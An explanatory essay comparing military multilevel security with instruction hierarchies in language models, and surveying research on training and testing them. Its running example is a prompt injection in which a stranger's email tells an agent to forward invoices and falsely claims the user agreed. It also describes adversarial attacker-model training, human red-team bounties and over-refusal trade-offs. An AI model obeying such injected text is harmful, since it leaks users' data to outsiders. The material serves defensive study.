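# Lessons from multilevel security for teaching models to rank instructions by privilege

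## Multilevel security and instruction hierarchies

Multilevel security (MLS) is the practice of handling information of several ranked levels on one computer system while preventing forbidden flows between the levels. It grew out of military computing in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the US armed forces wanted to do secret and unclassified work on the same machines. An instruction hierarchy, a much newer idea, is a ranking of text sources that a company trains its language model to follow when instructions from those sources conflict. The business that builds a chatbot outranks the person who types into it, and that person outranks a web page that the chatbot opens.

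Multilevel security and instruction hierarchies both separate privileges in a system shared by several parties, where some may do or see things that others may not. Military computing specialists worked on this problem for decades using labels and fixed rules, and left a long record of how such systems leak and why people stopped using them. Companies that train models to rank instructions face a similar problem with different tools, so that record is a reasonable place to look for failures to expect.

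### Levels, clearances and the rules of flow

The levels came from paper files. In March 1940 President Roosevelt signed an order letting officials mark documents Restricted, Confidential or Secret, and President Truman later added Top Secret. Originally, a document was meant to be Secret if its loss could lead to deaths, and Top Secret if it could lead to many deaths. People have clearances at matching levels, based on how thoroughly the government has vetted them. An official may read a document if her clearance is at least as high as the document's mark, or label.

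The government adds codewords to its most sensitive material, many of which stand for a particular operation or intelligence source. A reader must be cleared for the file's level and for every codeword on it, so a full label consists of a level and a set of codewords. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its codewords include all of the other's: (l₁, C₁) ≥ (l₂, C₂) exactly when l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂. Some pairs of labels have no order. For example, a person cleared only for Secret Crypto may not read a file marked Secret Nuclear, and vice versa.

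Computers fitted badly into this scheme. Paul Karger, then with the US Air Force, recalled switching more than a dozen times a day between a Confidential machine in one hut and a Secret machine in another, with an armed guard checking his pass on the way in. Putting both levels on one machine would have saved the walk, but nobody could rely on the operating systems of the day to keep them apart. As soon as programmers fixed one hole, somebody found another. The Pentagon was alarmed to find that its World Wide Military Command and Control System was open to Trojan horses, programs that do a useful job while secretly doing a hostile one. The response was to give up on separating levels and restrict the system to people with a Top Secret clearance.

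In 1973 David Bell and Len LaPadula proposed a model with two rules, which became the standard account of what an MLS system should guarantee. They apply to every process, that is, to every running program:

- No read up: a process may read a file only if the label of the process dominates the label of the file.
- No write down: a process may write to a file only if the label of the file dominates the label of the process.

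"No read up" carries the rule for paper documents over to computers. "No write down" was the new idea, and the textbook *Security Engineering* traces it to the fear of malicious code. Suppose an uncleared programmer leaves a handy file-sorting tool on a shared machine, and an administrator cleared to Secret runs it. The tool now runs at Secret with the administrator's access, so it is allowed to open a Secret file. It then copies the contents into an Unclassified file, where the programmer collects them. Nobody has read above their own level, so a ban on reading up would not have helped. A ban on writing down stops the copy, even if nobody has noticed that the tool is a Trojan horse.

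The rules only work if nobody can switch them off. Under discretionary access control, the usual arrangement in Unix, the owner of a file decides who may read it, so a Trojan horse running under the owner's account can change those permissions. Under mandatory access control, the system enforces its access rules whatever users or their programs do, because, according to *Security Engineering*, designers assumed that some code would be malicious or buggy.

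### Integrity: the same rules turned upside down

Bell and LaPadula dealt only with secrecy, which limits who may read a message. In 1975 Ken Biba pointed out that the same rules, with reading and writing exchanged, protect integrity, keeping data from being corrupted by limiting who may write or alter it. In the Biba model, a process may not read from a less trusted level or write to a more trusted one.

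In a hospital heart monitor, for example, a technician sets the calibration, which ordinary users need to read but must not change. The calibration therefore sits at a high integrity level and the users' processes at a low one. According to *Security Engineering*, telephone companies have wanted something similar, with a billing system that can observe the switching system but not influence it.

The ban on reading down protects the reader. A trusted program that takes in unreliable data may produce unreliable results, which then affect everything that depends on the program. A less strict version of the model, the low water mark principle, allows such reading but assigns each piece of data the lowest integrity level among everything that went into making it.

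Microsoft brought a version of Biba's model to ordinary desktop computers with Windows Vista. Windows labeled the browser and whatever users downloaded through it Low and most files Medium, and a Low process could not overwrite a Medium file. Microsoft kept the ban on writing up but dropped the ban on reading down, which would have made users confirm too many actions. Because an integrity policy doesn't protect secrecy and Windows added no secrecy rules by default, malicious code running at Low could still read most of the user's files and steal them.

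### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Rules like these need a mechanism to enforce them. A 1972 study by James Anderson for the US government described one and named it the reference monitor. It stands between programs and data and decides whether to allow each request. It must check every access, so that no program can bypass it. It must also be tamper-proof, and small enough for people to verify with analysis and tests that they can show to be complete.

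The requirement of small size shaped the engineering. The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could break the security policy, including hardware, software and operating procedures. Anderson hoped to keep the policy so simple that this base would stay small, but it rarely did. *Security Engineering* reports that builders struggled to make it much smaller than the operating system's entire kernel (its privileged core) plus many utility programs.

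The US Department of Defense turned the approach into a standard in 1985 with the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It graded systems from C1 to A1, and the first to earn an A1 was SCOMP, a communications processor with a minimal kernel and formally verified hardware and software. The department spent several billion dollars on multilevel security research between about 1980 and 2005, but the Orange Book went out of use in December 2000 and the research programme wound down, largely because the systems were expensive and awkward to use.

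### One stream of text with several authors

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Its input has no equivalent of the separate memory regions in which an operating system keeps different programs. The agent harness is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. It joins standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier answers and results from tools such as a search engine or a mail client into one text.

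The harness marks each message with a role to keep the sources distinguishable. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, defines five roles (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, and user messages from the end user. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages are the output of programs. Many people call the standing instructions at the top of a conversation the "system prompt", whoever wrote them, but in OpenAI's scheme most of these are developer messages. The application sets the role and the model never generates it, so this label, at least, comes from ordinary code.

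A developer might build an email agent for a small firm. The developer's message contains a confidential list of clients whose mail takes priority, and a rule that the agent must not send anything to an address outside the firm until the user has approved it. The user, an employee, asks the agent to read the morning's mail and answer routine messages. In one message, a stranger has written a paragraph to the AI assistant. In it, the stranger asks the assistant to forward the three latest invoices to an address he supplies, and says that the user has already agreed. The harness fetches this message with a mail tool and appends it to the conversation in the tool role. The developer's rule, the user's request and the stranger's paragraph are now all plain English text in one token sequence.

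If the agent forwards the invoices, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a less trusted source as an instruction with more authority. The programmer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and that this also makes them vulnerable. They follow their operators' instructions, but they may also follow any others that reach them, since "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". In his example, which is close to the stranger's trick, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence claiming the user wants private data sent to an attacker's address. In mid-2025 he thought there was a very good chance that a model would comply. He also doubted that a warning in the prompt would work every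 time, because a malicious request can be phrased in many ways and models do not behave identically from one run to the next.

### The published orderings

An instruction hierarchy is the model developers' answer to this, and OpenAI's is the more explicit of the two best-known ones. The company calls it the chain of command. OpenAI lists the levels from the top:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override.
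2. System: further rules from OpenAI, which it can vary by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from the builder of the application, along with some defaults in the Spec.
4. User: instructions from the end user, again with some defaults.
5. Guideline: weak defaults that context alone can displace. A request to talk like a realistic pirate sets aside the guideline against swearing.
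6. No authority: assistant and tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anybody else's message.

Until September 2025, the highest level on this list was called Platform and had the same authority as System, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The Spec also tells the model how to decide which instructions to follow. The model first gathers the candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority of the place where it appears. The model then discards any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level has superseded, and any that look like mistakes. It should ignore instructions in all other content, unless an applicable instruction of higher rank delegates authority to that content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model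 Spec* illustrates the ranking with two requests. A hard boundary rules out helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request outranks the Spec's lower-level policy against abuse.

The procedure gives a clear answer for the email agent. The stranger's paragraph arrives as tool output, so it never becomes a candidate, and its claim that the user has agreed carries no more weight than the rest of it. If the employee writes, "Do whatever the supplier's message asks," the supplier's text gains some authority, though presumably no more than the employee had to give, and the developer's rule about outside addresses still applies. Other cases are less clear. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects,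 and deciding when it does takes judgement.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since the October 2025 edition, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current edition, which groups the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The new edition keeps the ranking. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. He also noted that OpenAI's list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties as a separate item. According to OpenAI's summary, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and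 users direct the model's work subject to both.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ranks instructions less strictly in the document it calls Claude's constitution. The parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, its "principals", are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. They receive trust in roughly that order, but Anthropic says this is not a strict hierarchy, and users keep certain protections that an operator cannot take away. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' approaches differ more broadly, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue, and that the October 2026 revision has, if anything, widened the difference.

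### How the parts correspond

Any system that separates privilege has some version of the same working parts. The table pairs them.

| Part | Multilevel system | Model with an instruction hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Levels and codewords on files and processes | Roles, which the harness attaches to messages; quotation within a message, which the model has to recognise |
| Rule | Bell-LaPadula for secrecy, Biba for integrity | A ranking of sources, such as the chain of command |
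| Enforcement | A reference monitor in the operating system | The model's learned behaviour |
| Exceptions | Trusted subjects: programs with permission to break the flow rules | Delegation of authority to tool output or quoted text |
| Hidden channels | Covert channels: paths that carry information although nobody built them for it | Influence of low-ranked text that contains no open instruction |
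| Human use | Cleared staff working under the rules | Developers who write rules and assign roles; users who paste in text and approve actions |

A ranking of instructions is mainly an integrity policy, although people tend to associate multilevel security with secrets. The worry is that the agent might treat the stranger's message as a command, which would be just as serious if the firm had no secrets and the message asked the agent to delete next week's appointments. In Biba's terms, the stranger's text sits at the lowest level and the developer's rule near the top, and nothing from a lower level should alter what happens at a higher one.

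However, only the bottom of the chain of command works like Biba's model, because tool output and quotations are supposed to have no authority. Users rank below developers but can still direct the agent, and the developer's instructions prevail only when the two conflict. OpenAI's levels also form a single line, with no equivalent of codewords. An MLS system can put two suppliers' files in separate compartments so that neither supplier's files affect the other's, whereas the chain of command treats both suppliers' messages as text without authority.

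A secrecy policy is needed when the standing instructions contain something that the user or an outsider should not see, such as the email agent's list of priority clients. OpenAI clarified its language on the confidentiality of system and developer messages in its September 2025 revision. It also withholds some models' hidden reasoning from users and developers, except perhaps in summary. The ranking for secrecy need not match the ranking for authority. A confidential letter from an outside lawyer may be the most sensitive item in the mailbox, but it still has no authority over the agent.

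A failure of integrity often leads to a failure of secrecy. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions and send out the user's data. The email agent has all three, as would almost any useful email agent.

Strict versions of the old rules would prevent this, but they would also make an email agent unusable. The Biba model forbids a process at the user's level to read the stranger's mail. Bell-LaPadula forbids a process that holds the developer's confidential list to write to anyone below the developer, including the user. Under both rules, the agent could neither read incoming mail nor answer it. Training instead aims for a model that reads the mail without obeying it and uses the list without disclosing it. Putting the separation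 inside the model is attractive mainly because labels on files cannot express these distinctions. A reference monitor can detect that a process has opened a file, but not how the process uses the contents.

It is also where the comparison fits least well. An MLS kernel controls access by programs that its designers do not trust. The checker is separate from the program, and it only has to compare two labels and then allow or refuse the access. In a trained model, the same network that processes the stranger's paragraph also has to work out whether the paragraph is an instruction, whose it is and whether it conflicts with the developer's rule, so the stranger's words are an input to that decision. If the trusted computing base is everything whose failure could break the policy, then the whole model belongs to it.

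*Security Engineering* mocks a typical corporate policy under which "all staff shall obey", and asks whether the system enforces obedience or leaves users "on their honor". By that test, a model with an instruction hierarchy is on its honour, because the ranking describes what the company is training the model to do. OpenAI itself writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (reported in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The email agent's developer could instead have put the rule about outside addresses in the mail tool's code, so that the tool held every message to an outside address until the employee clicked a button. The invoices would then have stayed where they were, however the model understood the stranger's paragraph.

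## How a privilege order is trained into a model

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, published in April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described a method for training a model to rank its instructions. They argued that prompt injection, the extraction of confidential system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to abandon its safety rules) share a cause, which is that models gave a developer's instructions about the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, with full access to everything. Operating systems dealt with that problem by introducing levels of privilege, and the researchers proposed training similar levels into a model.

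### The 2024 recipe

"The Instruction Hierarchy" ranks the system message first, then the user's messages, then tool output. A chatbot still has to follow some lower-level instructions to be useful, so the paper separates those that are aligned with higher-level instructions from those that are misaligned. If a developer has set up a car-sales bot, a user who asks it to speak Spanish is giving an aligned instruction, and the bot should comply. A user who tells it to sell a car for $1 is giving a misaligned instruction, which the bot should ignore if it can and otherwise refuse.

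Aligned and misaligned instructions needed separate training examples. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed them at different privilege levels. They then trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-level text.

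The researchers treated tool output more simply, by assuming that every instruction in it was misaligned. They trained a second model to plant misleading instructions in search results, and then trained the first to answer as if those instructions weren't there. The model doesn't have to make the hard judgement of whether each instruction is misaligned, but a useful agent can't always ignore instructions in tool output. The email agent's user has asked it to answer routine messages, so it has to act on some of the requests in them.

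Wallace and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system message, without any training, worked much less well. But the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

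### The feasible-set rule

OpenAI's more recent method comes with a precise statement of the ranking. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, order the roles as system, developer, user and tool, and treat each role's instructions as a set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the instructions of role i. Starting from the top, the rule narrows the set one role at a time:

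Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A lower role's instructions therefore apply only if the model can follow them while still satisfying the instructions already in force from higher roles. Otherwise, the set of instructions in force stays the same.

In the email agent's case, suppose that OpenAI's system message contains nothing relevant. The narrowing then goes as follows:

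1. The developer's instructions leave only responses that keep the client list confidential and send nothing outside the firm without the user's approval.
2. The user wants the morning's mail read and routine messages answered. The agent can do this within the developer's rule by drafting replies to outsiders and asking the employee to approve them, so the user's request narrows the set further.
3. The stranger wants three invoices forwarded immediately. The employee has not approved this, so no response in the remaining set does it. The stranger's instruction drops out.

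The result is less satisfactory if the stranger asks for something smaller, such as putting his message at the top of the assistant's summary. Neither the developer nor the employee has forbidden this, and some acceptable responses do it, so the rule, read literally, keeps his instruction. The rule is therefore more permissive here than OpenAI's Model Spec, which gives tool output no authority by default, and the Biba model, which would not let a stranger's text alter anything at the employee's level.

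The rule is also rather coarse, because it handles all of a role's instructions together. If the employee asks for a summary of the mail and a copy of the confidential client list, no response can satisfy both her and the developer. Taken literally, the rule then discards both requests, whereas a sensible assistant would write the summary and withhold the list. The rule also takes the sets as given, so the model must still work out what each role has asked for and whether the employee really did approve the invoices.

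### Training against an attacker

Guo and colleagues built a set of training tasks around this rule. Each task has an instruction from a high-ranking role, a placeholder for a message from a lower-ranking one, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", to output valid JSON, or never to reveal a certain PIN. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a model that fails one probably followed the wrong instruction rather than lacked the ability to do the task.

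Grading by code also avoids a familiar problem: when another language model is the judge, the model in training may learn to fool it. The correct outcome depends only on the high-ranking instruction, so the grading program works whatever text goes into the gap. But the researchers had to leave out anything code cannot grade objectively, including jailbreaks.

During training, a separate attacker model fills the gap. It has no safety guardrails, and its own weights stay fixed. For each task it works through a loop:

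1. It reads the high-ranking instruction and proposes a message intended to make the other model break it.
2. The software inserts the message, gets a response from the current version of the model in training and runs the grading program.
3. The attacker sees the result and revises its message, until it stops or runs out of attempts.

The attacker's final message completes the training prompt. The model in training then produces several responses, and the program scores each one. A policy-gradient update, the standard step in reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the attacker always tries its attacks on the current version of the model, they get harder to resist as the model improves.

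A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever someone mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks state that the password is not confidential and have the attacker make a harmless request look forbidden, so that refusing counts as a failure. A version trained without these tasks had slightly higher average robustness (95.7% instead of 94.1%), so it would have looked better on robustness alone. But it scored lower on avoiding needless refusals (83.1% instead of 95.0%) and on helpfulness in safety tests (61.3% instead of 77.3%).

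### What the training changed

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The table gives the main results before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against human testers who revised their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System-user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| Developer-user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
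| System-developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat win rate against the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains extended well beyond the training tasks. With a safety policy in the system message, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the training had included no jailbreaks. Scores on science and mathematics tests barely changed. Chat quality fell slightly, but enough that a company that makes its money from chat would notice.

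The test with human attackers is more demanding than the prompt injection test, in which the model earned a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers and told them to keep refining their attacks. The successful attackers on each combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original. A second check on each response by the same model reduced the figure to 7.1%. The researchers also trained an attacker model against the finished model, whose weights they had frozen. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose gradually as it trained.

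Training did not improve performance on conflicts between system and developer messages. These are the two most trusted roles, and neither message has to look like an attack for them to disagree. The training may have improved resistance to suspicious text more than it improved use of the ranking. The gain on developer-user conflicts doesn't rule this out, because those conversations came from people trying to break earlier OpenAI models.

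### Five levels and ten orderings

Research on training usually covers three or four privilege levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses five: the platform's rules (level 0), the developer's system prompt (1), settings for an individual user (2), the user's message (3), and data or tool output (4). Any two levels can conflict, so the model has to learn which one takes priority in each of ten pairs.

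Their method is a form of preference training. Each example contains a prompt with a conflict in it, a response that follows the higher level and a response that follows the lower one. Training makes the right response more likely relative to the wrong one. For a conflict between level i and a lower-ranking level j, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(β·Δr − δ(i, j)).

Here Δr measures how far training has shifted the model towards the right response and away from the wrong one, compared with where it started. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The new part is the margin δ. A larger margin makes the training push harder to separate the two responses, and it depends on the levels involved:

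δ(i, j) = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i).

The margin thus grows with the distance between the levels and with the rank of the level being overridden. Tool output that overrides the platform's rules gets a margin of 4.8, the largest of the ten. The stranger's attempt to override the email developer's rule would get 2.7. If the stranger's message conflicted only with the employee's request, the margin would be 0.3, the smallest. It is odd to put the least pressure on this case, since many prompt injections work against the user.

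Bolliger and Jäger themselves compare their approach to Biba's, describing the ban on tool output overriding platform rules as a "no write up" constraint. But Biba's rule forbids all upward writes equally, whether a process at the lowest level tries to write to the level just above it or to the top. Grading violations by severity makes sense for a system that will get some conflicts wrong, since it is better for those to be the less serious ones.

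The researchers added special markers for the five levels to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and then trained it. The share of conflicts it resolved correctly, averaged over the ten pairs, rose from 24.5% to 83.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained model had never seen the markers and gave an empty response to about half of the conflict prompts. On the same conflicts without markers, the untrained model scored 66.0% and the trained one 79.3%.

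Ordinary preference training, with no margin, did nearly as well on the conflicts (81.4%), but the resulting model refused 12.0% of matched harmless prompts, against 5.7% with the margin. The trained model had the most trouble with adjacent levels, resolving 71.9% of those conflicts correctly, compared with 97.5% of conflicts between the top and bottom levels. A version trained with the top three levels merged into one scored only 51.1% on conflicts between the developer's prompt and an individual user's settings, so a model does not learn finer distinctions without being trained on them. These results come from a single small model, tested without adaptive attacks or agents taking real actions.

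### When nobody is attacking

Many of these tests involve somebody trying to break a rule. Ordinary disagreements, such as a developer wanting answers in English when a user asks for French, are simpler and probably more common. A multilevel system would treat both kinds of conflict alike because its decision depends only on the labels.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on plain conflicts of this kind, such as capitals against lower case, or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. When there was only one instruction, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the system message and the user disagreed, they followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. Telling the model that it must always follow the system message's constraint often helped, but the best result with that wording was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o. The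 models date from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, so the figures are now out of date.

All six models preferred lower case to capitals, whichever source asked for it. Three of the models were also tested with both instructions in the user's message, one of which had some kind of social authority behind it. When the ranking came from system and user roles, GPT-4o-mini sided with the higher-ranking source in 47.5% of the cases where it followed exactly one instruction. This rose to 70.0% when a CEO's instruction competed with an intern's, and to 77.8% when most experts backed one instruction. Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb such cues from ordinary text before any training on roles. They did not test a CEO's instruction in the user's message against a system message, so the study doesn't show which one the models would follow. But if the stranger who wrote to the email agent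 had signed himself as the finance director, he would have been using a kind of cue that swayed these models more than system and user roles did.

Open models differ widely in how often they put the system message ahead of the user's. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about language, format and style. Every model followed the individual instructions at least 94% of the time, but when the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system message anywhere from 10% to 96% of the time. To measure the effect of the system role, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and recorded how often the model followed the first one. Moving that instruction to the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29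 points less often. The role made almost no difference to Gemma-3-27B, possibly because that model's input format has no separate system role and joins the system text to the user's. Within the newer Gemma 4 family, the effect of the role grew with model size.

A model that favours the user may still be able to follow the system message. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that obeyed the system message in under 18% of the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Without further training, they altered numbers that a model stores while reading its prompt, strengthening the contribution of the system's instruction and weakening that of the user's. Obedience rose to as much as 92%. However, someone must tell the software which passage is privileged and which conflicts with it, and an instruction hierarchy leaves much of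 that for the model to work out.

The best commercial models do far better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, some between the system message and the user and others between the user and instructions in tool output. GPT-5.4 upheld the higher-ranking requirement in 98.3% of system-user conflicts and 97.2% of user-tool conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 93.1% and 100%. The averages across all 32 configurations were lower, at 84.6% and 69.6%. Some models did much worse on user-tool conflicts than on system-user conflicts. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on system-user conflicts and 61.2% on user-tool conflicts, and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%.

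Results also depended on the rule's subject and wording. On average, models respected a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Ordinary software could enforce the total ban more easily, by leaving the tools out. When the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance with the rule when users made direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. These tests use fixed attacks, which are easier to resist than a person who keeps trying, but they show that leading models of early 2026 can apply a short ranking reliably in many ordinary cases.

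### More levels and different labels

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses longer rankings. A coding agent may take instructions from project files, reusable skills, tools and several people, all with different authority. The paper's test, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. Instructions are ranked by numbered tags rather than by role, and a sentence at the start explains that the lower number wins. The prompts contain no attacks. In a typical coding task, one instruction asks for two-space indentation and another for tabs, and the model has to check which has priority.

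The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. Scoring is all or nothing, so a coding task counts as correct only if the program works and follows every winning style instruction, of which there are six on average. A model that got each of six instructions right 86% of the time, independently, would get all six right only about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). A model with 40% accuracy may therefore still get most of its priorities right.

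Some of the difficulty does come from the ranking, though. Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions but increasing numbers of levels and conflicts. From the easiest version (six levels, no conflicts) to the hardest (twelve levels, up to eleven conflicts), accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%, but that still leaves many failures. Twelve levels would also be a burden on the people who assign them.

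The researchers then changed only the way they wrote the labels, replacing numbers in which "1" ranks highest with scores in which the larger number wins. The ranking was the same, but accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the other four models, two did better with the new labels, one of them by 5.9 points, and two did slightly worse. In a further test, the researchers shifted each score by at most three without changing the order, and 16.4% of tasks switched between pass and fail for GPT-5.4. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but many of them don't show up in average accuracy, which changed by less than five points.

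Adding levels or changing the notation does not affect how a multilevel security kernel compares two labels, provided that the code is correct. A language model, however, receives its labels as part of the text, and an irrelevant feature of that text can change the outcome. Researchers have separately used probes of a model's internal activity to study how reliably it recognises the roles themselves.

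### Where the reasoning breaks down

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers some idea of what went wrong when a model fails to follow the privilege order. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide the task into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them, and producing a response that carries out the decision. They attribute each failure to the earliest stage at which the written reasoning or the response goes wrong, but acknowledge that the reasoning may not accurately record the model's computation.

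Identifying the instructions can be hard even when everybody is honest. In one example, the system message forbids sharing project details outside a company, and an email from outside asks when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the question is information to report. If the user wants the emails answered, it becomes a request that the agent might act on, and acting on it would break the rule. A label attached to the email in advance couldn't settle whether the question is an instruction, because that depends on what the user asks for.

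The researchers tested the effect of distance by inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the conflicting request. Failures generally increased, especially on formatting rules. When the two instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures were mostly failures to resolve the conflict. As the conversation grew, more of them came from losing track of the original instruction. In contrast, an access label on a file stays in force however many other files a process opens.

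When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety rules, more often than not its reasoning reached the right decision but its response broke the rule anyway. In one of the study's safety examples, a system message prohibited including a secret code in the response, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning noted the prohibition, but the pseudocode included the code.

Models are often better at spotting a violation than at avoiding one. In a small test with Gemma-4-31B, the system message required English and the user asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. Yet when asked whether the request conflicted with its instructions, or whether its answer had violated them, the model was nearly always right. Having models use this ability to review their own drafts cut failures on format rules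 by 81% to 99% across three models.

The gain was smaller against attacks that adapted to the model's responses. For GPT-5.3, the best result was a 45% cut in successful attacks, achieved by checking the input before the model answered. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the check had correctly flagged the input, but the model broke the rule anyway. A reference monitor, by contrast, blocks any access that fails the comparison.

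### Averages and universal rules

Reinforcement learning on conflicts aims at a high average score. In simplified form, IH-Challenge adjusts the model's weights θ to increase

J(θ) = E[g(y)],

where y is the model's response to a training prompt and g(y) is the grade, 1 for upholding the higher instruction and 0 for breaking it. The E denotes an average over the tasks, the attacker's messages and the model's own random variation. The five-level method minimises a different quantity, but that too is an average over examples.

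A multilevel rule has a different form. Biba's ban on writing up applies to every process p and every file f:

if p may write to f, then label(p) ≥ label(f).

A single exception, however rare, makes this claim false. Real MLS systems had bugs that allowed exceptions, but their builders could treat each one as a fault to find and remove. A model can violate its privilege order in one conflict out of a thousand and still score 99.9% on the measure it is trained to improve.

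Training against an attacker narrows this gap because it replaces random conflicts with ones that are difficult for the current model. But it covers only the messages that a particular attacker finds within its limit on attempts. The human testers of the retrained GPT-5-Mini were more persistent. They averaged 52 attempts per task and broke 11.7% of the tasks, even though only about 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

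## How a model tells who wrote a piece of text

A rule that compares labels can fail if the labels are wrong. If a program in a multilevel system could mark a Secret file Unclassified, it could release the contents without breaking either of the Bell-LaPadula rules. An instruction hierarchy also depends on accurate labels. The email agent can rank the stranger's paragraph below the employee's request only if something inside the model records who wrote each one.

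### Labels that programs could not write

The designers of multilevel systems kept labels out of reach of the programs that the labels governed. The kernel stored a file's label in its own records, alongside details such as the owner, and a running process's label in its own memory. The hardware stopped ordinary programs from writing to either place. A program could write "UNCLASSIFIED" at the top of a Secret file without changing the file's level, because the kernel never used a file's contents to decide its level. When data arrived without a label, for instance on a tape from another site, the Orange Book required an authorised person to state its level and the system to record the decision.

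People were easier to fool because they judged by what they saw on the screen. A program could collect passwords by displaying a convincing copy of the login screen. The Orange Book therefore required systems at its higher grades to have a trusted path, a connection between the user and the trusted part of the system that other programs could not imitate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the telephone network. Its control tones once travelled on the same channel as callers' voices, so callers could forge them. The telephone companies later moved the signals to a separate channel. These cases suggest that some outsiders will imitate a label if they can.

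### A label made of tokens

A language model receives role labels in the same sequence of tokens as the text. The harness puts special tokens around each message to mark where it begins and ends and which role it has. These tokens have their own numbers in the model's vocabulary, and a well-built harness never converts anything a user or stranger types into one of them, which makes the tokens themselves hard to forge.

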